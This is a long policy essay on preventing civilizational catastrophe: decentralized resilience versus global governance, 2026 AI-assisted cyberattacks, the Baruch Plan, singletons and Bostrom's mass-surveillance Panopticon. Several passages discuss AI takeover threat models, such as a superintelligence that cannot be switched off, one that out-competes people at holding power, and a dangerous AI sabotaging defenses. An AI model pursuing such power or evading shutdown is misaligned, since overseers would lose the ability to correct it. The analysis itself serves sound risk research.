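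Changing motives is more promising when only a few actors matter. Bostrom notes that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from its maximum can cut the chance of disaster by more than a third, far more than halving the residual achieves. Changing motives is again unpromising when the danger comes from billions of people each doing slight damage. If people became altruistic enough to give up 2 percent of their income rather than 1 percent to avoid causing harm, this would prevent disaster only where the harmful action saves them between 1 and 2 percent.

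### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a general way to stop dangerous acts in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that AI will be transformative, like electricity or the internet, but slow enough for institutions to adapt. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to produce clear gains in productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades too, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences.

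Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation for catastrophic risks is resilience, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It includes preparations to make harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, and to limit the damage if harm occurs. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever or whatever wrote the message. In biology, they would control dangerous materials and equipment, as Bostrom would, on the grounds that such controls work whether or not the terrorist used AI.

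They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect governments would need increasingly draconian enforcement. If most applications came to depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Defenders could lose access to useful tools while determined attackers trained their own. Power would also concentrate in a few companies and governments. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, society would have made its most likely problems worse in order to prevent a much more speculative one.

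This is a good argument against taking drastic measures merely because they might be necessary, but conditional stabilization does not require that. The argument applies mostly to preparations, since even a system on standby can concentrate power.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and competition among developers, which would increase resilience if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and better preparing governments to change course. This seems compatible with having some emergency option, as long as maintaining it does not require the central control they oppose.

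The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree is a concern. Two of the failures that might require drastic measures are a first strike between great powers and a race between states, so this is a large omission here. Measures such as secure software and good hospitals would not remove the incentive to strike first.

### Can defenses arrive in time?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes superintelligence more seriously but also wants to avoid central control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This is differential technological development with the added requirement that defenses not give more power to a central authority. Buterin mentions Bostrom's imagined world in which everyone wears a surveillance device, and objects that the central authority is often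 dangerous itself. He points out that governments funded research to make viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry testers that detect the new virus after a software update. Sixty percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak disappears within two months, without anyone being forced to wear a mask or stay at home.

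The story is only an illustration, but the mechanism is sound. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose the average would otherwise be 2.4. Precautions that prevent 60 percent of transmission reduce it to 0.96, and the disease dies out even though many people do nothing. If the average would otherwise be 10, the same precautions reduce it only to 4, and air filters would have to stop three-quarters of the remaining transmission just to keep cases from growing.

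*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the same approach to a scenario in which superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Buterin argues that defenses should "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, disagrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He would also prefer armor where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is impractical.

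He agrees that a careful, friendly AI could stop a particular biological attack with sensors and filters. But he fears that such an AI would be too far behind the dangerous one, perhaps by six months, and that the dangerous one would find an attack nobody had prepared for or sabotage the preparations. If every leading AI were untrustworthy, people might have no AI they could trust to build the defenses. In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure, so a six-month delay seems manageable.

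Both could be right about different dangers. A six-month lag would matter little against an attacker who needs new factories, but could be fatal against one who can use existing equipment. Kokotajlo accepts that defense has more room if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, and Buterin accepts that defense may not be enough if superintelligence arrives soon. Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralized defense, he says in *d/acc* that if liability rules proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

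### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents offer a test of these arguments. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software written for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers network access for later use.

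AI can replace some of the skill that ransomware attacks used to require. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A security specialist said that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially run a similar operation. The attack was still clumsy, and the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom.

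The NCSC's findings fit the case for resilience well. The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. None of these attacks required worldwide surveillance or an international ban to address, so the condition for stabilization was clearly not met.

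But if good practice could have stopped the attacks, many organizations were not following it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long". AI is also helping to repair these weaknesses. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects many organizations to remain unpatched for years, even if the best-defended ones improve quickly.

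Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks it will help attackers more at first. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's AI can easily tell whether it has broken in, and that a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's AI has no such clear sign of success, and it works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action.

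This example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organizations adopt AI slowly when mistakes could do serious harm, but it also poses a problem for their argument, because criminals have no such reason to wait. Slow adoption may protect society from accidents with AI while leaving it more exposed to attacks.

The autumn attacks may also be a poor guide to future attacks, since many of the attackers used cheap models rather than the best ones. On December 1 the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to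 patch within hours. According to the institute's own report, the test network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that a well-defended network would fall, but it suggests that last year's good practice may no longer be enough.

### Why biology may be different

Stopping nearly all attacks can be good enough in cybersecurity but disastrously inadequate in biology. Suppose 1,000 groups attempt an attack and good practice stops 99 percent of them. Ten successful ransomware attacks would cause serious but temporary disruption at ten organizations, whereas ten releases of pathogens that could each kill a billion people would be far more than civilization could survive.

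Computers are also much easier to repair than people. A company can send a software fix around the world in hours and restore lost files from a backup. A vaccine must be tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it, and it cannot help people who have already died. Defenders can repeatedly attack their own networks to find weak points, but they cannot release a pandemic to test hospitals. Attackers' motives also differ, since ransomware gangs, unlike the apocalyptic residual, want their victims to survive and pay.

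Protections put in place beforehand might also fail. Nielsen recalls that researchers accidentally made mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, far more lethal, and that later work made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. He mentions the concern that someone could do the same to smallpox. An attacker who can choose or alter the pathogen may be able to get around a defense that would work against a natural outbreak.

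Biological attacks are easier to defend against than cyberattacks in other ways. Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can attempt a cyberattack, but a biological attack still requires practical skill, as well as materials and equipment whose suppliers governments can control. Air filters also work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet. Milder measures might therefore be enough for biology, but they would have to be in place before the attack and keep up with the technology. If machines that make long stretches of DNA became as common as laptops, monitoring a few suppliers would no longer work, and the remaining defenses would have to stop almost every outbreak.

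## A singleton as a means of stabilization

Defenses against an easily made pathogen might have to stop almost every attack, and controls on suppliers work only if every country applies them. A singleton would be one way to ensure that every country does, since none could defy the authority at its top.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. A singleton's top agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition specifies how much power the agency has, but not who holds it or how well they use it.

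A democratic world republic qualifies as a singleton if no region could break away by force and no general could overthrow the elected government. If its member states kept their own nuclear weapons, it would probably not qualify, whatever its legal powers. The same test applies to a world dictatorship, which might not be a singleton if the dictator's generals could start a civil war.

A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one that people would hardly notice in daily life because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as those needed for security.

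An unusual case is a universal moral code that enforces itself. Suppose its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Following the code costs a person 10 percent of their income, and the better treatment would be worth 30 percent if everyone else followed it too. The benefit of joining exceeds the cost once more than a third of other people have joined, and after that self-interest can spread the code to almost everyone. Bostrom would count this as a singleton if the code were prescriptive enough to coordinate behavior worldwide. But the apocalyptic residual would care little about better treatment, so followers would also have to police those who refused to join.

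Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government. Today's UN meets neither part of his definition of a singleton. It cannot tax people or redraw borders on its own authority, and it depends on member states for money and soldiers. Any of five great powers can veto enforcement by the Security Council, so the UN cannot coerce the states most able to threaten it.

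### How a singleton solves coordination problems

Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton has only one independent actor at the top, and that actor can make everyone below keep an agreement.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could work. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's lose half their expected payoff because neither can rely on the other to be careful. If they agreed on total safety, a team that lowered its own safety slightly, by ε, would gain ε from its better chance of winning and lose only ε/2 from the greater chance of disaster. This net gain of ε/2 would cause the agreement to collapse. An agency that could detect the change and impose a penalty larger than ε/2 would remove the incentive to make it. Both teams would then choose total safety, the agency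 would never have to impose the penalty, and the teams' expected payoffs would double.

A treaty could include the same penalty, but a singleton could enforce it against even the strongest team. A singleton that consists of shared values might not need penalties, because teams that wanted the same things would care little about which of them won.

A singleton that can solve a problem may not want to. A dictator, for example, might let a dangerous project continue because it was useful. Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to have a lot of power. If "easy nukes" became possible tomorrow, a newly elected world government with today's police could not protect itself from being blown up, so it would not be a singleton. Uniting the world's governments would close the gap in global governance but not the gap in preventive policing.

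### A full singleton or a narrower authority

Stabilization may require much less than control over taxes and territory. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom argues that global governance would need to handle only problems that could devastate civilization, such as wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst commons problems. If only one technology were dangerous, an authority over that technology might be enough.

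Such an authority would still have to deal with a great power that broke the rules. For the "safe first strike" case, Bostrom suggests that a global institution could have all national nuclear weapons dismantled and keep some of its own in case a state tried to rebuild. But as the world's only nuclear power, the institution could probably dictate policy on many other matters, which would make it close to a full singleton. Alternatively, the authority could detect violations and leave the response to other states. This would concentrate less power, but it would work only if the warning came early enough and the other states were willing to act.

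A narrow authority also protects only against the danger its founders had in mind. If superintelligence led to one dangerous invention after another, states might need a new authority for each. An authority over AI might prevent many of these inventions, though not those that people could make without advanced AI.

Either kind of authority could arise in three main ways: states could agree to create it, one actor could impose it, or an AI could become the authority.

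### Agreement: the Baruch Plan

States came closest to creating an authority over one technology in 1946. That January, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department turned to a panel headed by the public administrator David Lilienthal. The panel largely followed the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

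The panel thought inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else who ran such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel left out punishments because it did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

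President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of June 14, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. States would face penalties for having a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work, and no great power could veto these penalties. Baruch warned that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner with secret preparation, which would leave little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

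Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes several Soviet objections to Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, also saw this problem, and wrote that the Soviets had only "two cards" to negotiate with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Inspections could also help the Americans choose targets for an attack,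 and the required openness might weaken the Soviet regime. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be American. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly.

On December 30, the Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

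### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy probably would not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the program. Many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, since most American troops had gone home. They also expected their monopoly to last for years, which made the threat of an arms race seem less urgent.

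Even negotiators who sincerely wanted an agreement would have struggled, because any sequence of steps left one side exposed for a time, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

The quarrel over the veto was probably less important. Critics such as Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other states could go to war whether or not it had a veto. Baruch's plan would have abolished the veto, but it did not create an agency capable of coercing the United States or the Soviet Union, so the Authority would not have been a singleton even if both had accepted the plan.

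*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from this failure, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024. One case does not show that such agreements are impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also see important differences between that case and AI. Today's great powers are less hostile to each other than those of 1946, which should help. But private companies are developing AI, monitoring it looks harder, and people may have to decide before they see anything like Hiroshima.

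The timing of negotiations also matters. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin negotiations before the bomb was finished. In any race, every competitor has some reason to want fair terms for the losers until the winner is known, but after that the winner would have to give something up to offer them. Bostrom makes the related point that a singleton created in advance could share benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever gets a decisive technology first.

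Governments may be unwilling to give up power until the danger is obvious. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the UN grew out of world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could increase support for a singleton. An agreement reached after the catastrophe would be too late for conditional stabilization.

### Dominance by one actor

If states could not agree, one might become strong enough to impose stabilization on the rest. Bostrom accepts that this would be satisfactory in theory, if stabilization were all that mattered. He imagines a superpower so dominant that it could act alone in a sufficiently dire emergency. Such a superpower would have a decisive strategic advantage, but it would not form a singleton until it could also prevent future challenges.

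A developer could turn a lead in AI into control in three steps. First, the capability gap widens as AI speeds up research. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Second, the leader uses its systems to develop weapons, defenses or methods of sabotage that rivals cannot counter. Third, it uses these to stop rivals from catching up, at least in technologies that matter for its security. It then no longer needs to do faster research than everyone else to stay ahead.

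Any of these steps could fail. Capability might grow slowly, or rivals might steal the leader's models. Factories and missiles take time to build even if an AI designs them quickly. The leader might also fail to recognize its advantage, or refuse to use it.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows that a large lead may not be enough. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Its planners did not know enough about Soviet atomic facilities to choose targets. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions and could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. The American public was also tired of war.

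Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Eliot's proposal would have used dominance to create an institution designed for agreement among states.

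The American monopoly on atomic bombs is good evidence that a lead in one weapon may not be enough, but it is weaker evidence about a lead in AI, which could improve almost every other technology. Atomic bombs could not find hidden facilities, plan a military campaign or run a factory, but a superintelligence might do all of these.

Trying to gain such an advantage could also start a war. Bostrom warns of this danger if one nation tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power. To see why, suppose a rival government values its independence at 1 and expects the leader to achieve dominance with probability p. As in the race model, the rival values a world run by the leader at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If it waits, its expected payoff is 1 − pe. If attacking now has an expected payoff of w, it attacks when

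pe > 1 − w.

If w is 0.3 and e is 0.8, the rival attacks once it thinks the leader has more than an 87.5 percent chance of success. If e is 0.6, waiting is always better. A leader could therefore reduce the risk of war by promising to share the benefits and respect other countries' self-government. But these promises would be hard to believe, because the leader would soon be so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking them.

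### The near tie of late 2026

In November 2026, no AI company seemed to have this kind of lead over its closest competitor, at least in publicly available models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

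Similar overall scores can hide differences in particular skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Since AI research involves a lot of software engineering, a company could be behind overall but ahead in a skill that would help it build a large lead. Either company might also have a better model that it has not released.

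The tie is even weaker evidence about states, because both companies are American and it does not measure the US lead over China or any other country. If the US government took control of both companies, the tie would no longer matter to a rival state, and their combined staff and computers might extend the American lead. National power also depends on chips, electricity, factories and armed forces, none of which the index measures.

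If states were nearly tied in the race to superintelligence, they might be more likely to reach an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal nuclear and conventional forces would have made a balanced bargain easier to find in 1946. But a close race also makes it more tempting to cut corners on safety. Near equality would therefore be more useful if states agreed on limits before the race became intense.

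### Rule by an AI

Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that states will not be able to stabilize the world. Technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars think states should respond by becoming a little "less liberal" and monitoring their citizens on a large scale. Torres objects that the spread of destructive power also weakens states' ability to enforce the law, so these scholars are relying on an institution that is losing its ability to protect people.

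Many political philosophers justify government by a social contract, in which people accept its authority partly in return for security. A state that can no longer provide security cannot fulfill its part of the contract. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution, at least at present, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, with a new social contract for the world after it arrives.

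Torres's solution requires a "friendly" superintelligence, so it works only if people can align one, meaning that they can make it reliably pursue goals that are good for them, and if it stays aligned once it is in power. Torres recognizes this and treats it as a new reason to prioritize the "control problem" of ensuring that such an AI benefits humanity. If alignment fails, the supersingleton would itself be a catastrophe. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes the main risk of superintelligence as a system that is better than people at holding power, and a supersingleton would need to be such a system.

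Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton's highest agency must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy. An AI that people can switch off against its will does not meet this definition, because whoever controls the switch has the final say and the AI is only their instrument. But if nobody can switch the AI off, nobody can correct a mistake in its goals, so full rule by an AI would require getting alignment right before the handover.

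Torres's claim that states cannot do the job is also open to doubt. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing surveillance technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities, and he expects the technology to improve. States could also use AI well short of superintelligence to help enforce the law. This would bring serious dangers of its own, but it means a supersingleton is probably not the only option.

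Timing is another problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does. If a cheap doomsday weapon is one of them, a supersingleton will arrive too late. And if developers are racing, they may need an agreement to slow down to solve alignment at all. Torres's route could then depend on the kind of coordination the supersingleton was supposed to provide.

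### The costs of having no rivals

A singleton, however it came about, would remove some of the current limits on the damage from bad government. Bostrom observes that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors and its people may move abroad. New technology can reach it from other countries, and the example of a more successful society can inspire reform. Before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, for instance, East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many left. Under a bad singleton, people would have no other system to compare with their own and no other country to flee to, and their rulers might stay in power indefinitely.

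A good singleton could preserve a variety of societies and let people move between them. It could compare the results of different laws, as federal countries can compare their states or provinces. But it would have to tolerate experiments that made its own policies look bad, and no outside competitor would force it to learn from them.

A singleton might also add another layer of bureaucracy. Bostrom notes that a global institution would be further from ordinary people than a national government, and might become rigid or drift from the public interest. How much this would matter depends on the kind of singleton. A superintelligence might administer the world with very little delay, while a world republic might need long negotiations among its regions. These negotiations could help prevent abuses, but they could also make the republic too slow to stop a catastrophe.

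An authority over a single technology would leave most existing protections in place, since states would still compete in everything else and people could still emigrate. But it would have no rivals in its own field. Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognize misuse, but he also wanted to forbid anyone else from doing research on atomic explosives. If the Authority had fallen behind what was possible, no competing laboratory would have revealed it, and the first sign might have been a bomb that its inspectors did not know how to look for.

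## Worldwide surveillance of individuals

Even a world government that every country obeyed would have to deal with the apocalyptic residual. No penalty deters these people, so police would have to detect each attempt during its preparation and arrive in time to stop it.

Bostrom writes that whether the police could catch a plotter during preparation depends on how long the preparation takes, how much of it an observer can see, and how far it differs from things people should be free to do. If it takes a year and requires a laboratory and unusual chemicals, the police have many chances to notice, and watching laboratories and suppliers may be enough. They have very few chances if the plotter needs only an afternoon with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, which looks much like repairing a lamp. To catch that person, the police might have to watch everybody, all the time, at home as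 well as in public.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines such a system and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. Bostrom calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

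The tag sends encrypted video and sound to data centers, where AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

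The system also has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the AI sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of those citizens vote to investigate.

If nobody has built a weapon before, the designers of the surveillance system would have no recordings of real plotters to train the AI on. They would have to describe the dangerous steps to the programmers and to the officers who review the alarms. With many thousands of officers around the world, one of them would probably leak the description.

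### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is hypothetical, and he claims only that falling prices may soon make such a system affordable. Whether the calculation is right depends on how one measures GDP. Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of chips and cameras, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for local staff because it adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table uses output figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and those for 2026 are projections.

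| Year | Population | Cost at $140 each | Share of GDP, market rates | Share of GDP, purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.6 billion | $1.06 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The claim was therefore true only in purchasing-power terms when Bostrom published it in 2019. It is now true on both measures, though partly because inflation has made $140 worth less.

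Surveillance would still cost considerably more than $140 a person. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, reports that analyzing video with a commercial AI model appears to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, analyzing one continuous feed for a year would cost $876, more than six times the target, not counting the tags, the network or the officers. Analyzing a feed for every person in the world would cost $7.3 trillion, or nearly 6 percent of world GDP at market rates. A simple program in each tag could reduce the cost by discarding uneventful footage. If it discarded nine-tenths, the analysis would cost about $88 a person, although plotters might learn to make their footage look uneventful.

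Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so save money on police, courts and prisons. But a government that promised to look only for weapons of mass destruction would lose most of those savings, because they come from using the system against ordinary crime.

### False alarms

Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is plotting mass destruction, for a total of 8,000 plotters. If the surveillance system flagged every plotter but also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter.

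In general, if *p* is the share of people who are plotters, *d* the share of plotters whom the system detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter caught is approximately

*f* / (*pd*).

Because *p* is so small, nearly all the alarms are false even when the system is right about 99.9 percent of people.

Bostrom thinks that if "easy nukes" had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent to reach that ratio, and 800,000 innocent people would still be flagged. But an alarm need not lead to prison. A thousand false alarms for each plotter might be bearable if each one meant a short conversation through the tag.

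A false-alarm rate must also specify a period of time. If 0.1 percent is the rate per year, the officers handle about 22,000 false alarms a day. If it is the rate per day, they handle 8 million a day, and an innocent person has about a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year. To keep the yearly rate at 0.01 percent, the system could raise only one false alarm for every 3.65 million person-days of monitoring.

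Human review could remove many of these mistakes. Suppose that in the variant with 100 citizens, each has a 5 percent chance of voting to investigate an innocent clip and a 20 percent chance of recognizing a real plot. If they judge independently, only 2.8 percent of the innocent clips will get at least ten votes, compared with 99.8 percent of the real plots. The ratio falls from 1,000 to about 28 innocent people per plotter. But the citizens all see the same clip, so if an innocent person appears to be assembling a bomb, most of the citizens may make the same mistake. Reviewing 8 million clips would also require 800 million viewings.

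Setting the system to flag fewer people would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more plotters. If it missed 1 percent of them, 80 would get through. If each could kill a million people, together they could kill 80 million, which is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population. If each could release a pathogen that kills a billion, two of them might be enough to cross that threshold.

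Watching fewer people would also reduce false alarms. Bostrom mentions a partial system in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. If the list covered 1 percent of the population and included 80 percent of the plotters, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 12.5 false alarms for each plotter on the list. This would be a great improvement for ordinary policing. But the 1,600 plotters not on the list would be free to act, and if each killed a million people, they would devastate civilization.

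A country that refused to take part would create a similar gap. If it had 1 percent of the world's people, it would have about 80 plotters of its own, and others could move there. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it was otherwise well governed and refused because its constitution protects privacy.

### Evidence from American phone records

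No government has run anything like the Panopticon, but the United States has collected records on most of its population. From 2006, under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) gathered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. These showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in 2013, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan government agency, then investigated it. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found that the program had been of "minimal value" against terrorism.

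Before an NSA analyst could search the phone records, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a particular number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach a million numbers.

The board received classified briefings and documents, and closely examined the 12 cases that the intelligence agencies had listed as successes for the program. It sorted the cases into seven categories, and a case could belong to more than one.

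| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Led directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

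The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whose phone number the NSA linked to one in Somalia. He and three others had sent money to the militant group Al Shabaab, but nobody accused them of planning an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and the board thought it might well have found him again without the program.

Officials had also cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it when Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, emailed an al-Qaeda courier the agency was already monitoring. The phone records later provided the number of one accomplice, whom the FBI already knew about.

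This is strong evidence that the program was unnecessary, because the agencies chose the cases and had an incentive to pick their best ones. It doesn't measure how many people the program deterred, but deterrence matters less here because the risk of being caught would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

The NSA's phone-records program is weaker evidence about the Panopticon, because a camera can show someone building a weapon on a kitchen table and a list of calls can't. But the Panopticon would also have to find people with no suspicious contacts, whereas the NSA started from people it already suspected. The finding that targeted methods can achieve most of what mass collection does when plotters communicate with known groups seems likely to apply to the Panopticon too. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on plotters who work alone.

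### Chilling effects

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also expected the program to have a chilling effect, meaning that people would avoid lawful activities because the government might learn of them. Journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of controversial organizations would have to stop calling, call less often or go to some expense to hide their calls. The board inferred this from people's incentives and did not measure how many had changed their behavior, so its report is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. The board found no evidence that officials had deliberately misused the records.

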